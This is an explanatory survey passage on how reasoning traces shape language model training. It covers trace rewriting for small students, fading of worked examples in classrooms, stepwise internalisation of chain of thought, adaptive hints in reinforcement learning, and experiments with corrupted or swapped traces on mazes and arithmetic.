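If long traces suit small students badly, developers can rewrite them. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to rewrite traces without "failed steps", which belong to attempts that the teacher later abandoned. A rewrite earned a higher reward if the student could have predicted its words without seeing the original, and if it left the student's prediction of the final answer much the same. It earned no reward if it still contained a failed step.

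The training set had 30,000 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers rewrote only the 8,819 with failed steps, then compared training on the revised set with training on the original traces.

| Student | Mathematics: untrained | Original | Rewritten | General: untrained | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.43 | 11.41 | 13.77 | 28.49 | 27.47 | 31.01 |
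| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.58 | 31.45 | 33.92 | 54.59 | 54.48 | 55.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.69 | 51.80 | 54.22 | 69.95 | 56.34 | 71.07 |

Rewriting the traces raised each student model's mathematics score by about 2.4 points, and Qwen showed a similar gain in all three runs with different random seeds. The largest difference was on general questions, where Qwen scored 14.7 points higher with rewritten traces than with the originals. Nearly all of that difference arose because the original traces lowered Qwen's score from its starting value of 69.95, a drop that the rewritten traces avoided.

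Removing failed steps explains little of this. When Luo and colleagues replaced the faulty traces with other DeepSeek-R1 traces that had no failed steps, Qwen scored 52.74 in mathematics and only 57.55 on general questions. The general score was 70.50 when the replacements were written by the original version of the rewriting model, which is closely related to the student. This suggests that familiar wording protected the general score. But rewriting randomly chosen traces, up to the whole set, never raised that score above 52.66, which familiarity can't explain.

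Llama-3.2-3B did best with a rewriter trained for it, but rewriters trained for other students also helped. Compared with training on the original traces, it gained 2.5 points in mathematics with its own rewriter, 1.6 with one trained for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 with one trained for the 1B Llama.

### What small students keep

Small student models may pick up the style of long reasoning traces without getting better at mathematics. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, published in November, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion weights on solutions from teacher models. They made six versions of each teacher by averaging, in different proportions, the weights of a model that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. They kept only problems that every version of a teacher had solved, so the difficulty stayed the same while the solutions got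 shorter.

Students used words such as "wait" more often when their teacher did. Kim and colleagues then looked for this habit in the weights. Fine-tuning had changed each layer in 16 main directions, and students of the long-reasoning teachers had five to eight of them in common. Removing the shared directions cut the hesitation words to 0.2% to 10% of their previous level and left short, complete solutions. These directions may not be uniquely responsible, because removing random ones of equal strength often worked nearly as well.

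Accuracy rose as the teachers' solutions got shorter, mostly because more of the students' responses finished before reaching the length limit. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer scores zero on that problem, even if its reasoning was sound. The limit may also partly explain why small models did badly with long traces in the 2025 experiments.

Training on shorter solutions still usually failed to improve these students. On 200 MATH problems, they scored lower after training on the teachers' solutions than before in 41 of 54 combinations of teacher, student and proportion, including six of the nine in which the teacher was purely the short-answer model. They may have had little left to learn, because their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and solve problems, and Kim and colleagues gave them only problems that a short-answer teacher could solve.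 That could explain why they didn't benefit from short, clean solutions, even though the expertise reversal effect suggests that such weak learners should.

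## Taking the steps away: fading in teaching and in training

If worked steps help beginners but can hold back more advanced learners, as the expertise reversal effect suggests, a teacher should provide fewer of them as a learner improves. Fading does this systematically. The learner studies a complete solution, then supplies one missing step in a similar problem, then two, and eventually solves a whole problem alone.

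The teacher can leave out the last step first (backward fading) or the first step first (forward fading). The problem about drawing a red ball and then a white one has a three-step solution, so fading it takes four tasks. In a lesson, each task would have its own story and numbers, but the table uses the same ones throughout to make the blanks easy to compare.

| Task | Backward fading | Forward fading |
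|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5; 2/4; 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 | 3/5; 2/4; 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 |
| 2 | 3/5; 2/4; ? | ?; 2/4; 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 |
| 3 | 3/5; ?; ? | ?; ?; 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 |
| 4 | ?; ?; ? | ?; ?; ? |

With forward fading, the teacher has to hide the later steps until the learner has tried the missing one, because the last line shows both fractions.

### Fading for students

The usual alternative was to follow each worked example with a similar problem, as Sweller and Cooper had done, so the student went abruptly from seeing every step to seeing none. *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) compared fading with these example-problem pairs in two experiments.

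In the first experiment, Maier taught a 45-minute physics lesson to two ninth-grade classes in the lowest of Germany's three school tracks. Both classes worked through four tasks on the cost of running electrical equipment, each with three steps. A class of 20 had backward fading, and a class of 15 had two example-problem pairs. Students in both classes had to supply six of the twelve steps, and they saw the full solution after each attempt. The second experiment randomly assigned 54 American psychology students to forward fading or example-problem pairs, and they worked on probability problems on a computer.

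Each experiment ended with a test of near and far transfer. Near-transfer problems had new stories and numbers but needed the same method. In one, a baker's assistant forgets the salt in 30% of rolls and independently burns 40%, and the student must find the chance that a roll is edible (0.7 × 0.6 = 42%). Far-transfer problems had new stories and numbers and also needed a different method. In one, a traffic light is green 70% of the time, and the student must find the chance that a driver gets through in the morning but has to stop in the evening (0.7 × 0.3 = 21%).

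| Test | Fading | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, near transfer | 79% | 62% |
| Electricity, far transfer | 36% | 21% |
| Probability, near transfer | 54% | 44% |
| Probability, far transfer | 39% | 43% |

Fading improved near transfer in both experiments. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in far transfer, and the slight difference in the second favoured the pairs. The school experiment is weak evidence on its own because it had only two classes and their teacher knew what the researchers expected. The second experiment used random assignment, which makes the near-transfer result more convincing.

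During the probability lesson, students with fading got 66% of the missing steps right, compared with 52% for students with pairs. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, fading's advantage in near transfer disappeared. They suggest that fading works by preventing errors, not by making students think harder about why each step is valid, which would explain why it didn't help with far transfer.

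However, the two groups didn't practise each step equally often. In each set of four tasks, students with forward fading had to do the first step three times and the last step once, while students with pairs had to do every step twice. If the first step was the easiest, students with fading would have made fewer errors even without learning more. Students who learn quickly also make fewer errors, so the adjustment can't establish that avoiding errors caused the learning.

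Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, tried to extend the benefit to far transfer by adding prompts. The prompts encouraged students to identify the principle behind each worked step, such as the rule that lets you multiply the two fractions. Across two experiments, the combination produced medium to large gains in both near and far transfer without taking more time. Self-explanation prompts achieve less on average, perhaps because each prompt here asked for one specific thing.

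*From Example Study to Problem Solving* (Renkl, Atkinson, Maier and Staley, 2002) found that students learned more when fading began with the last steps rather than the first. With this backward fading, a student can see everything the missing step depends on.

### Training a model to skip its steps

A student who completes a fading lesson still carries out the steps, but no longer gets them from the teacher. Researchers have often tried instead to get language models to answer without writing any steps, because every written token takes time and computing power.

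Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) developed the best-known method, stepwise internalisation, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (CoT stands for chain of thought). It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on problems with full chains of thought and answers.
2. Delete the first few tokens from every chain and continue training on what remains.
3. Delete a few more and train again, until the training answer contains only the final answer.

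Call the problem x, the tokens of the chain z₁ to zₘ and the answer y. After the first s tokens have gone, the loss is

L = −log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x),

and s rises from 0 to m on a fixed schedule. For 12 × 34, the full chain might give the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. At the next stage the model has to write 360 and 408 without having written 48, and at the last stage it writes only 408. Each deletion adds a little more work that the model must do internally.

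Deng and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Models that trained on bare answers from the start couldn't multiply numbers with more than four digits. Both kinds of model answer directly at test time, so the written steps must have helped during training. Mistral-7B reached just over 50% on GSM8K without writing steps, though it did better when it wrote them.

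The method can also fail if too many tokens are deleted at a time, which can destabilise training so that the model may never recover its accuracy. The abrupt switch from steps to bare answers in Yin and colleagues' experiment may have done harm for a similar reason, although their tasks were different.

Deleting the last steps first also worked much worse, the opposite of what Renkl's group found in students. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can work out early steps while it processes the problem, spreading the calculation over many tokens. A late step depends on the earlier ones, so the model has to fit it into the few positions just before the answer, a constraint that a student filling in the last step doesn't face.

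### What success without the steps means

A model that answers correctly without writing its steps may be doing the same calculation internally, or it may have memorised answers or found a shortcut that works on problems like the training ones. Memorisation can't explain the multiplication result, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. A shortcut is harder to rule out for word problems, where familiar phrases often indicate the method.

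Yijiong Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-Step in Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for the unwritten steps in models' internal activity. The study found traces of the intermediate results in models trained to skip their steps, but hardly any in models that were only told to answer directly. The performance of both was sensitive to how the problem was presented. A model can therefore internalise real intermediate steps and still be less reliable than one that writes them down.

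Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analysed a model that had learned multiplication by stepwise internalisation. The model stored products of pairs of digits and retrieved them to calculate later digits of the result. A model trained in the ordinary way got stuck on a solution that missed these long-range connections. When the researchers added a loss term that trained a model's internal activity to predict a running sum, the model learned multiplication without written steps. Written steps are therefore not the only way to guide a model towards the right calculation.

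Success at multiplication also doesn't imply that a model can learn to do without written steps on every task. The circuit theorems described earlier limit what a transformer can compute before it writes anything, but multiplication falls within that limit because shallow circuits can do it. On tasks outside the limit, no fading schedule could make the written steps unnecessary for problems of every length.

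Models can shorten their reasoning without anyone deleting steps. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several models on school arithmetic, common-sense questions and programming. The models' reasoning got longer as accuracy rose, then got shorter while accuracy stayed level. They compare this to how a person performs a new skill with conscious effort at first and automatically later.

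As the reasoning got shorter, however, the models did worse on tasks they weren't training on. This suggests that they were becoming specialised, but prolonged training on one task could have caused both changes independently. The share of correct reasoning also fell, even as more final answers were right. But Singh and colleagues counted reasoning as correct only if it skipped no steps, so shortening it could lower the share without adding any false statements.

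### Hints that shrink with success

Some recent reinforcement learning methods are closer to classroom fading. The model still writes a full solution, and developers put the help in the prompt and can reduce it as the model improves.

In this kind of training, a program checks several attempts at each problem, and the model learns from how the successful ones differ from the others. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. With G independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

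u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ.

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a set of eight attempts will include both successes and failures about 8% of the time. This rises to 99% at a 50% success rate, then falls to 34% at a 95% success rate. A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% is therefore very useful, but one that raises it from 50% to 95% reduces what the model can learn.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the length of each hint according to the model's results. The model first attempts every problem without hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the prompt on the next pass includes the first segment of a reference solution. Each further failure adds a segment, and each success removes one. On every pass, the model also attempts the problem without the hint. When a hinted attempt succeeds and all the unhinted ones fail,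 the model trains on its own successful solution as if it had never had the hint.

The chance that all K unaided attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴷ, and the hint shrinks on average once that chance drops below one half. With four attempts, this happens when the model solves the problem unaided about 16% of the time.

| Qwen2.5-3B, tested without hints | Four mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
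|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| Hints that adapt to success | 26.8% | 32.2% |

The gain on the three other benchmarks, which cover science and general knowledge, suggests that the model learned more than how to handle the training problems. But these runs made only three passes through the data, and with three passes the method splits each solution in half. A problem could have no hint on the first pass, half the solution on the second, and either none or all of it on the third. The results are therefore better evidence for giving hints after failure than for withdrawing them gradually. The model trained with hints also had extra supervised training on its successful hinted solutions, which the model without hints did not have.

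A small simulation by Phan and colleagues shows why permanent hints are a problem. It had hard problems that a model almost never solved by chance, and reference solutions that were sometimes wrong. On the hard problems, reinforcement learning scored 0% without hints and 99.5% with adaptive hints. A model that always saw the full solution could copy the final answer, and its accuracy without the solution was 1%, the same as guessing. Similarly, in training runs with a real model, full hints produced high rewards early on, but the model did poorly without the hints.

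In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to decide what help to give the student. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads a sample of the student's attempts and writes or revises advice for each type of task. The advice might cover how to find a second object after putting down the first. GPT-5.5 then checks whether the new advice helps on tasks held back from training. The student sees this advice in at most half of its groups of attempts and has none at test time.

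They tested the method with Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks.

| Training | Success without advice |
|---|---|
| No advice | 86.7% |
| Revised advice, in at most half of groups | 93.9% |
| Revised advice, in every group | 86.0% |
| Fixed advice | 78.6% |

Giving advice in every group produced no benefit once the advice was removed, which strongly supports letting the student practise alone. The poor result with fixed advice is harder to interpret, because that advice came from another project and was written for a different student. The 86.7% also comes from another research group and uses a different average. If you weight the six task types equally, as Zhang and colleagues did for their own score, the model without advice gets about 84.6%, so the gain from the revised advice is larger than it looks.

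Help didn't decline steadily in these experiments. In one ALFWorld run, the advice had almost disappeared by the middle of training, and GPT-5.5 then restored some of it for tasks that were still difficult for the student. In mathematics, where the help was the opening part of a reference solution, the average share shown to the student, Nemotron-1.5B, rose from 28.7% to 33.7% and then fell to 26.7% by the end of training.

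The student trained with the adaptive method still scored 62.4% on five mathematics benchmarks without hints. Reinforcement learning without hints gave 60.4%, and an older method that cut the hint from half the solution to a quarter at a set time gave 61.1%. These differences are small, especially since most of the benchmarks are short competition exams, but the adaptive method took about a third as many training steps as the older one. The hints gave only part of the solution, so the student still had work to do, which may be why it didn't become dependent on them.

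### Removing explanations all at once

Arif (2026) tested abrupt removal in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *From Classroom to Context Window*. Arif fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small language model, to correct grammatical errors in 19,892 sentences by learners of English. One version trained on incorrect sentences and their corrections. Another also had an explanation, generated by a program from the annotations in the data, between each sentence and its correction. For "It's difficult answer at the question", the explanation describes adding "to" and removing "at".

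The score combines precision P, the share of the model's edits that are right, with recall R, the share of the errors that it fixes:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

This gives precision more weight, because a wrong correction can spoil a good sentence. The table shows average scores out of 100 over ten runs.

| Training | Explanation at test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | No | 31.29 |
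| Corrections with explanations | No | 11.73 |
| Corrections with explanations | Yes | 64.17 |

Arif concludes that the model learned effectively from the explanations but depended on having them. The dependence is clear, but the score of 64.17 is weak evidence that the model learned about grammar. The explanations came from the reference corrections, so each one named up to two of the changes the model had to make. A model could score well by copying each named change into the right place. Explanations that gave only the type of error would be a fairer test.

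The model also never learned to write explanations. Arif masked them from the loss and trained it only to produce the corrected sentence, so it couldn't make up for a missing explanation by writing its own. The experiment is therefore quite different from training on a chain of thought. It removed information that the model had always received in its input, much like the full hints in the reinforcement learning experiments.

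Two design details may have made the dependence worse. Every training example in the second version had an explanation, so a prompt without one had an unfamiliar layout. Arif also kept the checkpoint of each model with the lowest loss on a separate set of sentences, which for the second version included the explanations. This favours models that use explanations well over ones that can do without them. Leaving the explanation out of a growing share of training examples would test whether fading could help, since the model would then train on the task it faces at test time.

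### Models that stop showing their reasoning

Fine-tuning can also remove steps that a model already writes. Reasoning models write a trace between special markers before they answer, but many fine-tuning sets contain no traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models on chemistry questions from such a set. They tracked accuracy and the share of responses with a complete trace, meaning one that has some content and a clear end, even if its reasoning is bad.

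Traces disappeared entirely from the chemistry responses of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this change. The models may have moved some of their reasoning into the ordinary response rather than learned to answer without steps, since each training answer gave an explanation outside the trace markers, before the final answer.

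A small difference in how the researchers laid out a missing trace had a large effect on Llama-R1-8B. They either left out the trace markers or included them with nothing in between. The model wrote complete traces for 0% of chemistry questions after training without the markers and 71% after training with the empty block. On GSM8K, the figures were 58% and 100%. The empty block's advantage is surprising because the loss rewarded the model for closing the block immediately. Qwen3-8B kept its traces better when the markers were absent, so neither layout is safe for every model.

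Losing the trace seems to matter more in arithmetic. After training with the empty block, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for 60% of GSM8K problems and got 80% of all problems right. It got 98% right when the trace was complete, which implies about 53% when it wasn't. The model may have dropped the trace more often on harder problems, so the missing trace may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 98% is good evidence that the model could reason as well as before on many problems but had become less likely to do so.

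Twist and colleagues also tried masking the empty block so that the model did not learn to write an empty trace. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept far more of their traces on chemistry questions, but Llama-R1-8B kept fewer, 62% compared with 71% without masking. Training on traces written by GPT-5-mini worked very well for some models, but Olmo-3-7B then wrote complete traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems. It usually started a trace but stopped before finishing it, mostly well before the length limit.

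## Right form, wrong content: training on corrupted steps

To find out what a model gets from the steps in its training traces, researchers damage one property of the traces and leave the others alone. They train one model on the damaged traces and compare it with a model trained on intact ones. Removing the steps can show only whether the model needs them. The table applies some of these corruptions to the pens problem.

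| Corruption | Training answer | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 4 = 12 pens. 12 − 5 = 7 left. Answer: 7. | Everything |
| Random digits | 8 × 1 = 46 pens. 90 − 2 = 3 left. Answer: 7. | Layout, wording and the kind of calculation |
| Shuffled steps | 12 − 5 = 7 left. 3 × 4 = 12 pens. Answer: 7. | Every sentence, but the 12 appears before the step that produces it |
| Deleted step | 12 − 5 = 7 left. Answer: 7. | One correct step, with no source for the 12 |
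| Swapped trace | 4 × 6 = 24 chairs. 24 − 7 = 17 left. Answer: 7. | Layout and a valid calculation, for a different problem |

If a model trained on corrupted traces scores about as well as one trained on intact traces, it didn't need the corrupted property to do well on that test. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model has also learned to write corrupted traces, which may hurt its answers at test time. Researchers also need to compare against a model trained on answers with no trace. If that model scores 88% and one trained on irrelevant traces scores 82%, the irrelevant traces didn't help, even though 82% may look impressive by itself.

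### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces for mathematics problems, all written by the model QwQ-32B-Preview and all reaching the right answer. They then corrupted the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each version. To change whole steps, they split each trace wherever it backtracked, checked a result or changed direction. They left the tidy solution after the trace unchanged. For comparison, they trained another copy on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

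| Training traces | Average of four benchmarks | AIME 2024, correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7 | 5 |
| Intact | 66.3 | 12 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 11 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 9 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 4 |
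| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 3 |

The starting score of 56.7 seems to be a mistake. The four scores it averages have a mean of 54.2, which is also the figure the researchers give elsewhere. With that correction, the model trained on shuffled steps finished slightly above its starting score instead of slightly below it.

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that exam and 0.8 points on the four-benchmark average, so the small differences in the table mean little. Training on wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those. Removing a fifth of the keywords gave an average of 62.3, removing half gave 65.9 and removing all gave 63.0. Removing half has no obvious advantage over removing a fifth, so differences of 3 or 4 points are probably luck.

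Shuffling lowered the score on every benchmark, by 10 points on average, which is hard to attribute to chance. On MATH, the model answered 37 fewer of the 500 problems correctly.

The digits are more puzzling, because the model coped with 70% random digits but collapsed when all of them were random. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each digit has a chance c of being replaced by a random one from 0 to 9, which will sometimes match the original. Then

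P(correct digit) = 1 − 0.9c and P(any particular wrong digit) = 0.1c.

When c is 0.7, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that writes the most likely digit will still write the correct one, if it can work out what that is. When c is 1, all ten digits are equally likely, so the training answers contain no information about the right one. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model can learn from very noisy numbers, which is a weaker claim than saying the numbers don't matter.

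### Structure as dependence between steps

The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li and colleagues didn't vary headings or numbered steps, which "structure" could mean in everyday use. Shuffling mostly broke the dependencies between steps, because steps now used results that hadn't appeared yet. It didn't change the markers around the trace, the separate solution or the sentences inside each step.

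The models trained on corrupted steps produced responses that looked like long reasoning, but the steps didn't follow from one another. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, the model wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The model trained on shuffled steps also wrote more than the one trained on intact traces, averaging about 5,600 tokens on MATH problems compared with 3,600, and used twice as many reflective phrases.

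The model trained with all the steps deleted saw only final solutions, so it is the closest thing to a control without traces. It scored 49.5, below the untrained model, perhaps because it had learned to answer in about 500 tokens. The model trained on shuffled steps scored 6.6 points higher than this control, and the one trained on steps from other problems scored 5 points lower. Relevant steps seem to have helped even in the wrong order, while coherent steps from the wrong problem were worse than no steps.

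*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence that relations between steps matter. A language model turned long traces into trees, where a new branch marks a return to an earlier point, and a classifier then predicted from each tree whether the final answer was right. This classifier was on average about 5.6 percentage points more accurate than one that used only the trace's length. For DeepSeek-R1, the two scored 77.1% and 72.4%, when guessing would give 50%. Excessive branching was a common sign of a wrong answer, but it may not be the cause, since a hard problem could lead to both.

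### The same deletion with two teachers

If dependence between steps matters, deleting steps should do more harm when later steps rely on them. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* with two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Both solved the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers.

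The two teachers, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, reasoned differently. An automatic labeller classified 33.3% of DeepSeek's steps as proposing a new idea and 62.0% as developing an existing one. For gpt-oss, the shares were 22.5% and 74.6%. DeepSeek was also more likely to follow one proposal with another without working out the consequences of either.

The researchers deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace and retrained the students. The students that learned from gpt-oss lost more accuracy than those that learned from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek students' scores barely changed, and a few rose, such as Qwen3-8B's on MATH-500 and AIME 2025.

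This could be because a trace full of abandoned ideas has fewer essential steps for its length, so random deletion is more likely to leave them all in place. If a trace has k essential steps and each step has a 10% chance of being deleted, all k remain with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% for 5 essential steps and 12% for 20. However, the gpt-oss students started with higher scores, and the two teachers differ in style, so redundancy may not be the whole explanation.

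A filtering experiment supports this. Li, Xi and colleagues ranked DeepSeek's traces by the share of steps with words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on the full set, 59.6% when trained on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2% when trained on the half with the most. When they instead dropped the longest fifth of the traces, the score fell to 54.5%, so length alone can't explain the gain. The words themselves probably aren't the cause, since removing them from QwQ's traces had made little difference, but they are a sign that a trace keeps changing direction.

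*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces* found where some of the redundancy lies.

In a 2026 study of traces for post-training, cutting a short stretch from the middle of a trace changed the model's answer less than cutting the beginning or the end. That experiment didn't retrain the models, but it suggests that a random deletion will often remove text the answer doesn't need.

### Traces from the wrong maze

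Mathematical traces in ordinary language are hard to check automatically. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, where the answer is a path from start to goal and the trace records how a search algorithm called A* found one. For each square n, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A square three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The algorithm repeatedly explores the square with the lowest f and adds its open neighbours to the list of candidates. Each line of the trace records one of these operations, so a program can replay the trace and find any illegal one.

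The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In one version of the training set, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had a trace from another maze.

| Training traces | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on mazes with random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|
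| None | 10.0% | – | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, yet they found paths as well as, or much better than, the models trained on correct traces. New random starting weights and a different shuffle of the traces gave similar results for the mazes with random walls.

Swapped traces still show which squares are next to each other and how costs rise along a route, which a model trained from scratch has to learn. The models trained on correct traces may also have been at a disadvantage, because they had to keep track of a long search. A model that has learned to produce a generic search can't lose track in the same way. Across all the test mazes, 31% of traces from the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes were malformed, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart.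 Many responses ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a valid path.

Mixing correct and swapped traces worked worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell to between 60% and 65% when a quarter, half or three-quarters of the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. A model trained on a mixture cannot predict whether the trace it is writing will help it find the path, which would explain the drop.

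Their test on a pretrained model gave a different result, although they describe it as largely consistent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops and tested it on mazes with long corridors. It scored 78.2% after training on paths alone and 99.3% with correct traces, but swapped traces gave no improvement over paths alone, at 76.6%. On caves, training on paths alone worked best. They suspect that pretraining had already included maze problems, so Qwen may have needed to learn only the answer format.

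### School problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach to arithmetic, using iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems that records which quantities each step should use.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem asks how many organs the marsh has, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, so the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also mentions walruses, which the solution should ignore. The solution counts as five operations, including the steps that only write down or copy a number.

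A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. It defines every quantity before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. It ends with the quantity the question asks for.

The researchers trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. They also trained models on swapped traces, without traces, and on traces with a scrambled opening. In the "30% shuffled" version, they randomly reordered all the tokens in the first 30% of sentences and left the rest intact. Li and Cao's shuffling instead moved whole steps.

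| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

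A model that always answers 0 would get about 15% right, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the final answer 0. Swapped traces therefore left the model with almost no useful ability beyond the training range.

The swapped model did much better within the training range, at 82%, but the model trained without traces scored 88%. Both averages are raised by easy problems, since nearly half of the problems need four operations or fewer. The swapped model solved almost all of those, but only 57% of problems with nine operations and 30% of those with eleven. It seems to have solved short problems without help from the trace it was writing.

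The scrambled traces helped. With 30% shuffling, the model solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, compared with 18.0% without traces. A second training run gave 38.1%, so the advantage wasn't limited to one run. No trace from this model passed the checks, because the checker can't parse a scrambled opening. The scrambled tokens still include the names and values from the early steps, and the later steps are in order, so the model could do the easy early calculations internally and write out the rest.

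The model trained with 10% shuffling did as well as the clean model. The differences between them are too small to interpret, because two runs of the clean model differed by more than ten points at 23 operations.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

Even the model trained only on clean traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Doubling the training hardly changed the share at 23 operations.

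At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 366 of these traces, a reader could detect the failure without seeing the problem, mostly because a line made no sense. The other 384 had correct arithmetic and properly defined quantities, but nearly all used a wrong quantity somewhere.

In 234 traces, the answer survived because the wrong quantity still led to the right value. For example, one trace added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of its organs, but both were 0. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are rarer in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers aren't limited to 23 values and zeros are less common.

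The standard of validity is also strict, because a single bad step makes the whole trace invalid. Even if 98.4% of steps are valid, only about 69% of 23-step traces will be valid, assuming errors are independent. A trace that fails the check may therefore be sound except for one step.

Answers are still much more likely to be correct when the trace is valid. On the 23-operation problems, the clean model was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% when it wasn't. A valid trace can end in a wrong answer because the checker tests which quantities a step combines, but not whether it combines them correctly.

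The same decline with difficulty appeared in mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues found that 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace when the problems were within the training range, but only 51.8% did on the hardest problems.

### Whether short solutions show planning

Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, found that their models calculated only the quantities a question needed, and took this as evidence that the models had learned to plan. But the training traces never contained an unnecessary step, so Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on clean traces. The original models therefore learned to leave out unnecessary steps from the training answers.

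In ordinary iGSM problems, the question always asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, so a model could work towards the end without planning which steps to include. To test whether models did this, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. If the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands, for instance, the total number of organs would be irrelevant.

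Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the original question, which suggests that the model had partly learned to work towards the end of the chain. But more than 90% of these answers still contained no unnecessary steps, so the model was usually responding to the new question. The test weakens the evidence that the model plans, but it doesn't rule out planning.

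### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement looks smaller once each result has a control without traces beside it.

| Task and model | Correct traces | Irrelevant traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, small model trained from scratch | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% |
| Corridor mazes, pretrained Qwen3-8B | 99.3% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
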